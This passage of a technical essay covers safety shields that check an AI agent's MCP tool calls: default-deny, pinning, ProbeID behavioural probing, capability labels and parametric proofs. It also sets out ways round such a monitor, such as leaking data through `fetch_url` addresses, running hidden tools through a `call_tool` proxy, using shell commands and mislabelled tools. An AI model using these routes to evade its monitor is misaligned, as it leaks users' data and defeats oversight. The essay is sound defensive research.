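Servers that run on the user's own computer are a more direct danger. The client often starts such a server as a local program, and Model Context Protocol notes that both might run with equivalent privileges. Malicious code in the server, or in the command that starts it, could then read files or send data without any tool call for the shield to check. In the game, this gives the environment new outcomes after every action. Model Context Protocol's security document recommends showing users the exact start-up command, asking for their approval, and running the server in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. Approval can't restore the proof, but a sandbox can if it prevents the server from affecting anything that the model tracks.

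Other programs and agents may also use the new server. If a second agent can open links to the same documents, a link may be open just after the first agent has called `revoke_link`. The second agent is part of the first agent's environment, and its actions add outcomes that the old model doesn't contain. The engineers can either separate the two agents' documents and accounts or add the second agent's possible actions to the model and recompute W.

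The table gives the effect of each change and the action it requires. "Sound" means the old shield still keeps every run out of bad positions.

| Change | Effect on the winning region | Old shield | Action required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool added; old outcomes unchanged | Same or larger | Sound if the agent never calls the new tool; may block too much | None for safety; to use the tool, model it and compute again |
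| Tool removed; every winning position has another allowed action | Same | Sound | Delete the tool from the list |
| Tool removed; some winning position relied on it | Smaller | Unsound | Compute again before new runs; deal separately with runs outside the new region |
| Any tool except `stop` removed; stopping is always possible and safe | Same: all non-bad positions | Sound | Delete the tool from the list |
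| Tool altered; all new outcomes stay in W wherever the old shield allows the tool | Same or larger | Sound; may block too much | Update the model; compute again only to remove unnecessary blocks |
| Tool altered; some new outcomes lead out of W | Can lose positions, gain them, or both | Unsound | Block the tool, treat this as a removal, and compute again |
| Tool altered without anyone noticing | Unknown | Proof void | Detect the change, then treat the tool as altered |
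| Server connected that can affect files, links or other tracked facts by itself | Same or smaller | Proof void | Isolate the server, or model its effects and compute again |

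## Does blocking every unknown tool keep the guarantee?

Blocking every unknown tool keeps a shield's guarantee intact when a server adds a tool. It can fail when a known tool changes, or when a known tool is so general that the agent can use it to do an unknown tool's work. Under this policy, called default-deny, the shield compares each proposed call with its action alphabet A. If s is the current position, the rule is:

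**Default-deny: if the call matches an action a in A, and a is in Allowed(s), pass it on. Otherwise block it.**

The alternative is a list of forbidden tools, which would let `upload_file` through on the day a server added it.

Saltzer and Schroeder included default-deny among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "fail-safe defaults" and crediting E. Glaser with suggesting it ten years earlier. Their rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", and their main argument is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If engineers forget to permit something harmless, a user soon runs into the refusal and complains, whereas if they forget to forbid something harmful, the system works normally and the gap may go unnoticed. This argument applies to every tool that appears after deployment, because the agent's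 engineers can't have considered it.

### Three conditions

After a server adds a tool, the old proof still holds under default-deny if:

- every call passes through the shield,
- every known tool still has only the outcomes that the model lists, and
- no known tool can stand in for an unknown one.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the need to check every access "complete mediation". An agent can bypass a shield in the MCP client if its software has built-in tools, such as a file editor, that don't use the client. Less obviously, the software might run a different version of a call than the one the shield checked. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) prevents this by forwarding only the arguments it has checked. It also rejects unknown tools and any argument that a tool's schema doesn't allow.

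Remembered decisions can undermine complete mediation too. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a system must update them whenever permissions change. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that checks the requests a running tool makes to the operating system. It stores each decision for the rest of the run, and it can extend permission for one file to its parent folder and everything inside. If someone moved a confidential file into that folder during the run, the agent could then open it without a new check.

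Even a shield with verified code depends on tools behaving as described. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, but it assumes that tools "perform only declared effects" and that nobody can tamper with the path from monitor to tool. If a known tool changes and the shield detects the change, default-deny blocks the tool. In the proof, blocking the tool is equivalent to removing it, so it can shrink the winning region W.

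### Tools that can do almost anything

The requirement that no known tool can stand in for an unknown one is the hardest to meet, because many agents have at least one general-purpose tool. Suppose the office agent also has `fetch_url`, which opens a web page, and the engineers have modelled it as changing no facts. A web address can carry text, so an agent that has read a private file could send the file's contents to any website by including them in the address it requests. As with `upload_file`, Rule 1 doesn't cover the tool, so the shield would allow the request. The engineers' model omitted this outcome from the start, and the tool itself hasn't changed since deployment.

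A shell, which runs any command the agent writes, is worse. *Tether* (2026) illustrates this with a rule in Dogwood, a policy language that denies by default. The rule forbids uploading a file that the agent has copied from a list of servers and not rewritten since. If writing and copying files are separate tools, the rule can refer to each action directly. With a shell, every action is a string of text, so the rule becomes an approximation. A command can copy a file using the usual copy program, an archive, or a short script, and a list of forbidden patterns is unlikely to cover every method.

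Proxy tools hide new actions most directly. A proxy tool such as `call_tool` takes another tool's name as an argument and runs that tool. If the server behind the proxy gains `upload_file`, the client's tool list stays the same, but the agent can run `upload_file` through `call_tool`, which the shield already allows.

For proxies, a fairly good remedy is to treat each inner tool as a separate action, so that `call_tool` with `read_calendar` and `call_tool` with `upload_file` are different entries, and to have the shield block any inner name that isn't in A. This works less well for web requests. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, restricted tools to approved internet domains and found this too coarse, because reading a social media post and publishing one can use the same domain. For shells the approach works badly, and replacing the shell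 with several narrow tools is usually safer.

*AgentBouncer* checks the operating-system requests behind a command, so it doesn't have to interpret the command itself. It can block a harmful request inside an otherwise useful tool and let the rest proceed. It also starts from a list of request types that changes far less often than a list of MCP tools. But these requests reveal little about purpose. Adam and colleagues note that the same `write` request can save a file, send data over the network or pass data to another program. *AgentBouncer* uses a language model to judge requests that its prepared profile doesn't cover. That may work well in practice, but a language model's judgement can't replace a step in the shield's proof.

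### Five ways to handle an unknown tool

An operator can hide an unknown tool, block calls to it, ask a person, run it in a sandbox, or admit it after a review. The choice affects safety and how much work the agent can do.

Hiding a tool means leaving its definition out of what the client passes to the model. The agent then wastes no calls on a tool it can't use, and any instructions embedded in the tool's description never reach it. The shield must still block calls to hidden tools, because a model can write a call to a tool it has seen named elsewhere, perhaps in a malicious document. One advantage of showing the tool and blocking it is that engineers can see from the log of refused calls which tools would be worth reviewing.

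If the shield asks a person for approval, the approval should cover one exact call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties each approval to a hash of the complete call, a short code that in practice changes if any part of the call changes, so an agent can't get approval for one message and send another. But people tire of these requests. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists "consent fatigue" among 38 threats to systems that use the protocol. Adam and colleagues add that permission prompts rely on the user understanding what, for example, a shell command will do.

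Approval creates a further problem for a shield that tracks facts. Suppose a person approves a call to the unknown tool `share_folder`, which opens a public link to harmless documents. The approval may be reasonable, but the shield still has "no link open" on record, so it will later allow `done` and the run will break Rule 2. To prevent this, the person would have to tell the shield which facts the call changed, as well as whether to allow it.

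A sandbox can preserve the proof for a single tool, just as it can for a whole server. Suppose the operator runs a new tool, `summarise`, on a company machine with no network, no confidential files and no access to the link-sharing service. The tool can't change either fact, so the engineers can model it as an action that changes nothing, and the shield can allow it when at least two calls are left, or three if a link is open. The proof then depends on the sandbox rather than on the tool's code. The operator can't sandbox a tool that runs on someone else's machine, and calling such a tool already sends its arguments outside the company.

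Sandboxes also block useful work. Adam and colleagues compared several protections in three programming scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one scenario, a tool described as writing a file also sent usage data over the network, which matters if the code is secret. A single sandbox around the whole server with one fixed policy gave the correct result in only three of the six cases. It blocked a settings-file change that the user had requested, and it let out the hidden usage data and a secret key.

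The researchers' own method got all six cases right. Its example policy begins with `deny(all)`, but the policy applies to effects, such as network or file access, rather than to tool names. A program analyses the tool's code and lists every effect the tool could have. The developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, and the client sends a policy for that sandbox with each call. The analysis also checks that the developer hasn't left any effect unwrapped. Six cases on one server are a small test, and the method requires developers to modify their tools. The researchers say the method would also need a way to prove to the client that a remote server is running the analysed code.

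Of the five options, only admitting a tool after review makes the tool an ordinary part of the shield. This option requires the engineers to model the tool and recompute the shield.

### An example from OpenAI

ChatGPT's controls for organisations offer several of these options. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* uses "app" for a connection to an outside service and "action" for what the app can do, which corresponds to a tool. For apps that support it, an administrator chooses what happens to actions that appear later:

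- Enable all new actions.
- Only enable new read actions.
- Disable new actions.

The last setting denies newly added actions by default. It doesn't change actions that were already enabled, and some apps don't offer the choice. Defaults for whole apps depend on the plan. New apps generally start disabled in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, while apps start enabled in Business workspaces.

The middle setting isn't safe for a rule that depends on what the agent has read. Suppose a server adds `read_salaries`, which only reads. The office shield has no entry for it, so it doesn't record that the agent has seen private data. A later `send_external` would pass the check and could leak the salaries.

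A separate setting controls when ChatGPT asks the user for approval, with levels from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". OpenAI applies these levels only to conversations. For its Workspace Agents, the person who builds the agent decides which actions need approval, so an administrator can't assume that one setting covers both.

The controls for an organisation's own MCP servers are stricter. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. When the administrator refreshes the list, new actions start disabled, and the administrator can compare the old and new versions of any existing action that changed.

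The snapshot fixes the tools' definitions but not the code behind them, so it doesn't show when only a tool's behaviour changes. OpenAI also notes that calls can fail if the live tool no longer fits the snapshot, and that administrators get no notice when this happens. An agent with an open link could therefore find out that `revoke_link` is gone only when it tries to use it.

### What makes a tool unknown?

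Default-deny needs a test for whether a tool is the one the engineers modelled. The shield can compare names, versions, definitions or behaviour, but each test misses some changes.

| What the shield compares | Same name, new definition | Same definition, new behaviour | Same definition, new host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Version | Detects it if the version also changes | Detects it if the version also changes | Usually misses it |
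| Hash of the definition | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Responses to test calls | Detects it if a test response changes | Detects it if a test response changes | Detects it if a test response changes |

A name is weak evidence of identity because anyone can copy it. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so clients rely on a server's web address or its location on the computer. Adding the address to the record would at least make it possible to detect when a server moves to a new address.

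Pinning means recording a tool's version, or a hash of its definition, and refusing the tool if the record no longer matches. Version pins work best for software that the operator installs, but they often cover less than they seem to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeated the same calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although the recorded versions stayed the same:

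- Three were weather tools with normal content updates.
- One recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers drifted gradually until, after 55 days, they had reached the maximum distance from the originals.
- Three changed their error messages when the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same versions. The servers relied on another software library whose version the pin didn't fix.

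None of this is evidence of an attack, and new weather data wouldn't affect the office rules. Pinning every library would probably have prevented the three changes after reinstallation, but it can't prevent changes to an online service that a tool uses.

A hash of the definition detects any edit to the name, description or schema, including a harmless rewording. The text must be prepared the same way before each hash. Bharti got 34 false alarms in 781 comparisons between hashes from two programs because only one of them removed surrounding spaces first. Bharti also tested whether auditors of the MCP registry could save work by rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% found only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti therefore recommends a recheck whenever a hash changes, plus a regular sweep of the whole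 registry. The hash rule is more useful for a shield, since the client can compute a hash each time it fetches the tool list.

### Testing behaviour with ProbeID

ProbeID tries to detect what a definition hash can't, by checking whether a tool still answers as it did when the operator admitted it. It works in five steps:

1. At admission, a program generates up to 512 test calls, or probes, that fit the tool's schema, and records the trusted tool's responses. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps.
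2. Before using a tool, the system secretly picks m of these probes and sends them to each candidate, meaning each tool that might be the trusted one.
3. It compares every response with the recorded one and gives the difference a score from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different).
4. It averages each candidate's scores and selects the candidate with the lowest average.
5. It refuses to choose if even the lowest average is too high, or if the two lowest are too close together.

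The number of probes needed depends on the margin g, which is the gap between the genuine tool's expected score and that of the closest wrong candidate. Let n be the number of ordinary tools, k the number of impostors and d the accepted error rate. Chen and colleagues prove that picking the lowest average gives a correct tool with probability at least 1 − d if the genuine tool is among the candidates and:

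**m > (2/g²) log(2(n+k)/d)**

The logarithm is natural. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent measurements is far from its expected value. For one candidate, the chance of an error of g/2 or more is at most 2·exp(−mg²/2). Summing this bound over all n+k candidates and requiring the total to stay below d gives the formula. If every average is off by less than g/2, the genuine tool must have the lowest average.

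With a margin of 0.2, ten candidates and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 50 × log(400), or about 299.6, so the system needs 300 probes per candidate and 3,000 calls in total. Increasing the number of candidates to 100 raises the probes per candidate only to 415, while halving the margin to 0.1 with ten candidates raises them to 1,199.

A shield usually has only one candidate, the tool at the address on record. With no other candidate for comparison, the system accepts the tool if its average is below a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the same formula with n+k = 1 gives the number of probes needed to reliably refuse a replacement, which is 185 in this example.

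Chen and colleagues tested this version on an agent doing 16 tasks with servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. They replaced the servers with copies that had identical definitions but sometimes returned wrong values. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the 16 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it, and the system with ProbeID refused no calls to the genuine servers. The benchmark's task success score was perfect in every case, so an operator who watched only that score wouldn't have noticed the wrong values.

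The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never reached the changed behaviour. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix. Its probes used names of matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine tool and the copy both reported that the matrix didn't exist. The generator could make only seven different probes from the other tool's schema, and none triggered the change. For both tools the margin was zero, so the formula gives no guarantee, however many probes the system sends.

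The checks in that test took 126,428 probe calls. A simpler comparison that counts any difference as 1 took 8,412 and left 8 tasks with wrong values. Chen and colleagues chose that setting after seeing earlier results, and a difference of one task means little, but the reduction in calls is large. The simpler comparison suits tools that always return the same output for the same input, and works less well for tools whose outputs normally vary.

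Using ProbeID with the office agent would be harder. Probing `send_external` sends real messages, so the operator would need a test account or a copy of the server. Tools that keep state between calls also have to start each round of probes from the same state. In one experiment, a counter that increased with every call failed to match its own record until the researchers used a fresh copy for each round.

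More fundamentally, ProbeID compares responses, so it can't detect harm that leaves them unchanged. A version of `share_link` that exposes earlier drafts may return the same kind of address as before. A version of `revoke_link` that waits an hour to close the link may still reply "link closed". To catch these changes, the operator would have to test the effects directly, for instance by trying to open the link from outside after revoking it. Even then, a passed test is evidence only about the calls the operator tried, while the shield's proof has to account for every possible outcome.

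### How much usefulness does default-deny cost?

A strict operator might treat a tool as unknown after any change to its definition. Applied to an agent with 20 tools, the shares that Liu and colleagues measured (32.5% of original tools modified and 22.1% deprecated) give:

- 6.5 tools that still exist but that the shield blocks,
- 4.4 tools that are gone under any policy, and
- 9.1 tools that the agent can still use.

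So the agent loses about 11 of its 20 tools, between six and seven of them because of default-deny. The estimate assumes that the agent's tools are typical of those in the study, that the engineers modelled each server's first version, that the servers now run the latest one, and that nobody has reviewed the changes in between. It doesn't cover a fixed time span. It also leaves out new tools, which the shield would block too, including those that replace deprecated ones.

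A larger share of tasks than of tools is affected, since one missing tool can stop a whole task. If a task needs four of the original tools and tools change independently, all four would still exist in 37% of cases but would all be unchanged in only 4%. If the four tools always changed together, the figures would be 78% and 45%. Real tools probably fall somewhere between, because tools on the same server often change in the same update.

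Reviews reduce the loss considerably. If a tool stays in service for an average of r days before it is redefined, and each review takes t days, the shield blocks it for t/(r+t) of the time. With illustrative values of 90 days in service and five days for review, that is about 5% of the time, so about one tool in 20 is blocked at any moment.

Operators can also avoid blocking tools for trivial edits. Liu and colleagues recorded many update patterns that don't break old calls, such as a new description or an additional optional argument. If the schema still accepts the old calls, the client could keep giving the model the approved definition, and the shield could allow only calls that fit it. The operator then accepts the risk that the tool's behaviour changed in the same update. A strict policy would at least have prompted someone to check for that.

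Keeping the old definition can even help the agent. In one of their tests, a train-ticket tool gained arguments for minimum and maximum price. GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains. An agent using the old definition wouldn't have sent those arguments, so its search should have worked as before if they were optional.

### The case for a looser default

The strongest reason to doubt default-deny is that refusing an action can be dangerous. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci questions whether denying access is still always the safe choice now that software controls cars, planes and connected devices. The office agent has a small version of this problem if the server renames `revoke_link` to `unshare` while a link is open. Default-deny then blocks the only tool that could close the link, so the run can no longer satisfy Rule 2.

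Allowing unknown tools wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the shield can't determine whether `unshare` closes links or does something else, such as sharing a folder. It is better for the operator to prepare for the refusal, as for a server breakdown, by giving the agent a second link-closing tool that the shield already recognizes, ideally one the company runs itself. The operator can also alert a person who can close the link by hand.

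Another objection is that people switch off protections that get in their way. Adam and colleagues expect users to disable blanket restrictions quickly, and Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles. A slightly looser policy that stays on might therefore prevent more harm than a strict one that users turn off. This is a good argument for quick reviews and for ignoring trivial edits, but a weaker one for letting unknown tools run beside confidential files, where a single call can cause an irreversible leak.

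An operator who wants to try new tools freely can give them to a separate agent with its own account, no confidential files and no permission to share links. That agent can't break Rule 1 or Rule 2, whatever the new tools do, as long as its account keeps them away from the company's files and links.

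## Can a shield be written for kinds of tools instead of named tools?

Engineers can write a shield for kinds of tools. An agent can then use a tool that appears after deployment once someone has identified its kind, without anyone recomputing the shield. This removes much of the drawback of default-deny, but the guarantee now depends on someone classifying the new tool correctly.

A shield written for kinds of tools is parametric, meaning its rules contain labels or variables that the operator fills in at runtime. A label is a declared property of a tool, such as "sends data outside the company". A variable stands for an unknown quantity, such as the strength of a train's brakes, and the shield relies on an upper or lower limit for it. The research described here uses labels for software agents and variables for trains, robots and aircraft.

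### A rule that covers `post_webhook`

Suppose the office server adds `post_webhook`, which sends data to another company's program at a web address. As with `upload_file`, the original Rule 1 doesn't cover this tool because the rule refers to `send_external` by name. Default-deny would prevent a leak, but only by blocking `post_webhook` in every run, including those that never touch private data.

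To avoid both problems, the engineers can give each tool any of four labels:

- `reads_private`: a call may read private data.
- `sends_outside`: a call may send data outside the company.
- `opens_link`: a call may leave a public link open.
- `closes_links`: no link is open once a call has finished.

Rule 1 then becomes:

G(`reads_private` → G ¬`sends_outside`)

`send_external` and `post_webhook` both carry the label `sends_outside`, so the shield applies the same rules to them. The engineers worked out these rules before `post_webhook` existed. The shield allows `post_webhook` when at least two calls are left, or at least three if a link is open, and blocks it once the agent has read private data.

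Four yes-or-no labels give 16 combinations, few enough to work out in advance. A tool that fetches a confidential file and emails it to a customer in one call would carry both `reads_private` and `sends_outside`. The second G in the formula includes the current step, so the shield never allows that tool.

### The soundness condition

The method works because the agent can finish properly from every position in the office shield's winning region W using only `revoke_link` and `done`. The operator promises to keep these two tools available, so the engineers can compute W from them and then check every other kind of tool against W.

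Let Post(s, k) be the set of outcomes that a label, or combination of labels, k permits in position s. The shield allows a tool of kind k in s if Post(s, k) ⊆ W. The label is sound for a particular tool t if:

**Post(s, t) ⊆ Post(s, k) in every position s where the shield allows k**

Everything the tool can actually do must lie within what its label permits. If so, every outcome of the tool also lies in W, and the induction behind the original proof still works. It works for any number of tools, even if tools are added or removed between calls.

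The two tools that W relies on are the exception. If `revoke_link` disappears and no other tool has the label `closes_links`, the shield is unsound in the same way as a fixed-list shield. The operator can reduce this risk by running `revoke_link` on the company's own machines. The engineers can also prepare a second shield for periods when no tool closes links.

`reads_private`, `sends_outside` and `opens_link` are warnings about what a tool may do, so an unnecessary one only makes the agent less useful. For example, if a tool marked `reads_private` returns only public data, the shield will block later messages unnecessarily. This is still safe, because the shield allows nothing after a private read that it wouldn't also allow before one. `closes_links`, however, is a promise about what a tool will do, so giving this label to a tool that closes links an hour late or occasionally fails to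 close them breaks the guarantee.

### Adding capability labels to MCP

The office example assumes that the rules and labels already exist. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the rules from possible harms and getting the labels from MCP servers.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It can list events, update an event and send an email. When a user books a medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the appointment as the reason. This compromises the user's privacy, although there is no attacker and every tool works as intended.

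To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from fields such as aviation that looks for dangerous interactions between parts as well as faulty parts. For the calendar agent it goes as follows:

1. List the people affected, here the user and the other attendees.
2. Write down what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the attendees want to hear about changes in time.
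3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information.
4. Identify behaviour that could cause the loss, such as an email that includes private details.
5. Decide which losses are worth preventing, and write requirements for them.
6. Translate the requirements into formal rules about where data may flow and in what order the agent may call tools.

This produces two rules. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient, and the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee after every update to an event.

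To enforce the first rule, software has to identify which data is private and which tools send data out. Doshi and colleagues would replace MCP's optional annotations with mandatory tags. Each server would tag its tools with at least their capabilities (such as read-only or execute), the confidentiality of their data, and whether their outputs are verified or untrusted. A tag can also have the value "unsure". A rule could then block private data from flowing to any tool with the `external_write` capability, which `post_webhook` would have, and ask the user when it is unclear whether data is personal.

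The rules can forbid a flow (blocklist), require one (mustlist), or allow one without asking the user (allowlist). The remaining cases go to the user for confirmation.

Because this scheme attaches confidentiality to the data, an agent could in principle read a private file and still send an unrelated message. The office shield can't permit that, since it records only whether the agent has read something private. A rule that allowed only unrelated messages would be difficult to enforce, because a tool's output normally enters the model's context and can influence everything the model writes afterwards. Doshi and colleagues mention several possible remedies, including hiding sensitive values from the model, but don't settle on one.

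The idea was tested with Alloy, a language for logical models. Its analyser searches all runs up to a chosen length for one that breaks a rule. It quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an external email when there were no policies, but found none once the policies were in place. The policies still allowed harmless runs, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants without private details.

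So the policies prevent the leak in this model, at least in runs up to the chosen length, and still let the agent work. The check assumed correct labels and used the calendar agent's three tools, so it didn't test what happens when a server adds a fourth. Doshi and colleagues hadn't yet built the software to intercept calls. They also leave for future work how much effort labelling takes, how often users would have to confirm something, and how well the method covers real tools.

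The proposal also doesn't include synthesis, which would help when rules conflict. For example, Doshi and colleagues suggest a cautious policy that blocks `send_email` once the agent has called `list_events`. Suppose a developer also requires an email after every update. An agent that lists the events and then moves a meeting must then send an email but isn't allowed to. A synthesised shield would look ahead and block `update_event` after `list_events`. That would be safe, but the agent could no longer move any meeting it had looked up, so the developer would learn before deployment that the policy was too strict.

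### The annotations MCP already has

MCP has had a small set of behaviour labels since March 2025. The table uses the definitions from the Model Context Protocol (2025) schema.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true |
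| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations changes its environment, may destroy data, isn't safe to call twice and may reach the outside world. The annotations about destroying data and repeated calls have no meaning for a read-only tool.

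For the office rules, `openWorldHint` comes closest to `sends_outside`. Model Context Protocol suggests a policy that blocks open-world tools in sessions that have accessed private data, which is nearly Rule 1. But none of the four annotations identifies tools that read private data or tools that open or close links, so the operator would have to supply those labels separately. For example, `read_private` and a tool that looks up public holidays could both be accurately annotated as read-only and closed-world.

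Pessimistic defaults are also of little use to the office agent. They would give an unlabelled tool all three warnings and no promise, so the shield would block it in every position, as default-deny would.

It is unclear how often a client would need the defaults. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%) had annotations. But in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry and found that the annotations were widely used. Their sample covers only servers they could reach, which may explain part of the difference.

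### Who vouches for a label?

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, clients are to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, and under the schema they should never base decisions about using a tool on those annotations. When developers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with one it couldn't trust. The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

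Annotations proposed for Model Context Protocol are now assessed on whether each is "a hint or a contract". An annotation is a contract if its value depends on it being true, and contracts should be enforced by other means, such as access controls. A shield's labels are contracts by this test, since a single false label can invalidate the proof.

The operator should therefore keep its own record of labels and pin each one to the reviewed definition, so that the label stops applying if the definition changes. A company that runs both the server and the client can send its labels in `_meta`, a field for custom data, but other organisations' clients won't be able to interpret them.

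A marketplace can also review labels for its users. OpenAI requires developers who submit plugins to set the read-only, destructive and open-world annotations correctly, and lists wrong or missing annotations as a common reason for rejection. Such a review catches some mistakes, but it also shows that developers often mislabel their tools.

Few clients currently act on the annotations. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the code of 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect to MCP servers. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not affect whether the software asked the user before running it. One exception was Codex CLI, a coding agent, which skips the question for tools marked read-only and not destructive, or marked non-destructive and closed-world.

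### Wrong labels

If `post_webhook` is added without the label `sends_outside`, the shield lets the agent call it after reading private data. The condition Post(s, t) ⊆ Post(s, k) fails, so the proof does not cover what follows.

Yao and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often this might happen. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval under default settings. If every application required approval for each tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that are annotated as safe. Including destructive tools that their search program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%, calculated over all 41 applications and kits.

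Some of these annotations may be correct by MCP's definition. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive because nobody can take it back. Under MCP's schema, a tool that only adds things isn't destructive, and a sent message arguably just adds something. OpenAI tells developers to set the destructive annotation to true if the outcome is irreversible or hard to reverse, so the same email tool would count as destructive there. A shield needs one definition of each label that applies to tools from every server.

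Written descriptions don't settle the matter either, because they may not match the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients check for mismatches before showing a tool to the model, and disable tools that deviate from their declared behavior. If the operator has the code, a program such as the one Adam and colleagues used can list a tool's possible effects, and engineers can compare that list with the tool's label. For a tool on someone else's machine, the operator has to rely on trust, tests, or limits on the data it receives.

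### Labels that are too broad

A broad label is easier to get right but blocks more. Yao and colleagues looked at tools that their search program had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. In the 25 applications, asking about every tool not marked safe raised the share of cases in which the user would have to approve such a tool from 32.5% to 82.6%. A shield that blocked these tools instead of asking would lose that much useful work. The figure may be different for harmless tools in general, because these had looked suspicious to begin with.

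`post_webhook` has the same problem if the office also uses it to notify the company's own monitoring system. Those calls send nothing outside, but the `sends_outside` label applies to the whole tool. The engineers can split the tool into two actions by address and label only the one that permits outside addresses. The shield then has to check the address in every call, and the operator has to make sure the system at an approved address doesn't forward the data elsewhere.

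The meaning of "outside" can also vary. Model Context Protocol notes that an external entity may be anything beyond the company network or beyond the user's own computer, depending on where the server runs. If the developers of two servers interpret `openWorldHint` differently, a rule that uses it will be too strict for one server or too loose for the other.

### Effects that no label describes

The soundness condition assumes that the model tracks every fact that the rules depend on and the tool can change. The tool `grant_access`, which gives a colleague temporary access that the agent must later withdraw, fits none of the four office labels. With no labels, the shield would treat it as harmless and let the agent finish while the access was still in place. Adding the missing fact requires changing the model and recomputing the shield.

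Trofimov and Novikov describe a travel agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within the budget, but together they exceed it. A label such as "spends money" can't prevent this on its own, because the shield would also need to track the running total. The agent then cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. To plan for that, the shield would also need to know which purchases the agent can reverse.

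Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which tool calls can leave a task in an inconsistent state. In one, a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent pays again. `idempotentHint` helps a little, since it indicates whether a repeated call is harmless, but it doesn't let the agent find out whether the first payment succeeded. For each problem, they work out what a tool would have to disclose or offer to rule it out, and MCP's annotations can't fully express any of these requirements.

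Developers are discussing richer vocabularies, and by March 2026 they had filed five proposals for new MCP annotations or related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. But no vocabulary will cover every future tool, so a sound one needs a label for "has effects not listed here", and the shield must block any tool with that label. Labels on single tools may also miss harm that arises only when particular tools are combined.

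### Proofs with unknown quantities

In the second form of parametric shield, the proof itself contains unknown quantities. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) developed this form for physical control. Its shields start with cautious limits on the unknowns and allow more actions as measurements narrow those limits.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x, travels at speed v, and can command braking of strength B. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The shield knows only a lower limit for θ and an upper limit for φ, so the braking it can count on is:

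**b = θ_low × B − φ_high**

The train needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so it is safe as long as x + v²/2b ≤ e. Before each control step, the shield checks that the train could still stop by e if it carried out the proposed command until the next step. If not, the shield overrides the command, for instance by braking fully.

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. With limits of 0.8 for θ and 0.2 for φ, the guaranteed braking is 0.6 and the stopping distance is about 333 metres. If measurements tighten the limits to 0.95 and 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.9 and the stopping distance falls to about 222 metres, so the train can safely keep its speed for longer.

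The engineers write all this down in a shield specification. It lists the known constants, the unknowns and their limits, the permitted control actions, the physical equations and the safety condition. It also contains an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout every permitted run, such as x + v²/2b ≤ e. The states that satisfy the invariant form a self-sustaining set, so they do the same job as W, although they needn't be the largest such set. Before deployment, the engineers prove that:

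- the invariant implies safety,
- every permitted action preserves the invariant,
- at least one action is always permitted,
- tighter limits never turn a state that satisfied the invariant into one that doesn't, and
- each method for deriving a limit from measurements is valid.

At runtime, a component called the inference module updates the limits. Measurements contain random errors, so a limit derived from them could be wrong. Averaging n equally weighted measurements shrinks the margin of error in proportion to 1/√n. Each update uses part of a safety budget, which is the total chance of failure that the operator accepts. Feng and colleagues prove that if the real environment fits the specification and the run starts within the invariant, the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget. When the budget runs out, the limits stop improving but the shield keeps working.

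The agent can learn when to update the limits and which measurements to combine, but it can't see the measured values while it chooses. Otherwise it could pick the measurements with the most favourable values and get a limit that is too loose. For the same reason, the module doesn't reuse a measurement in later steps.

Feng and colleagues tested the shields on four control tasks, one of them in two variants. The table gives average scores at the end of training (higher is better) and the average number of crashes during training without a shield. For the version with fixed limits, the researchers switched off the inference module.

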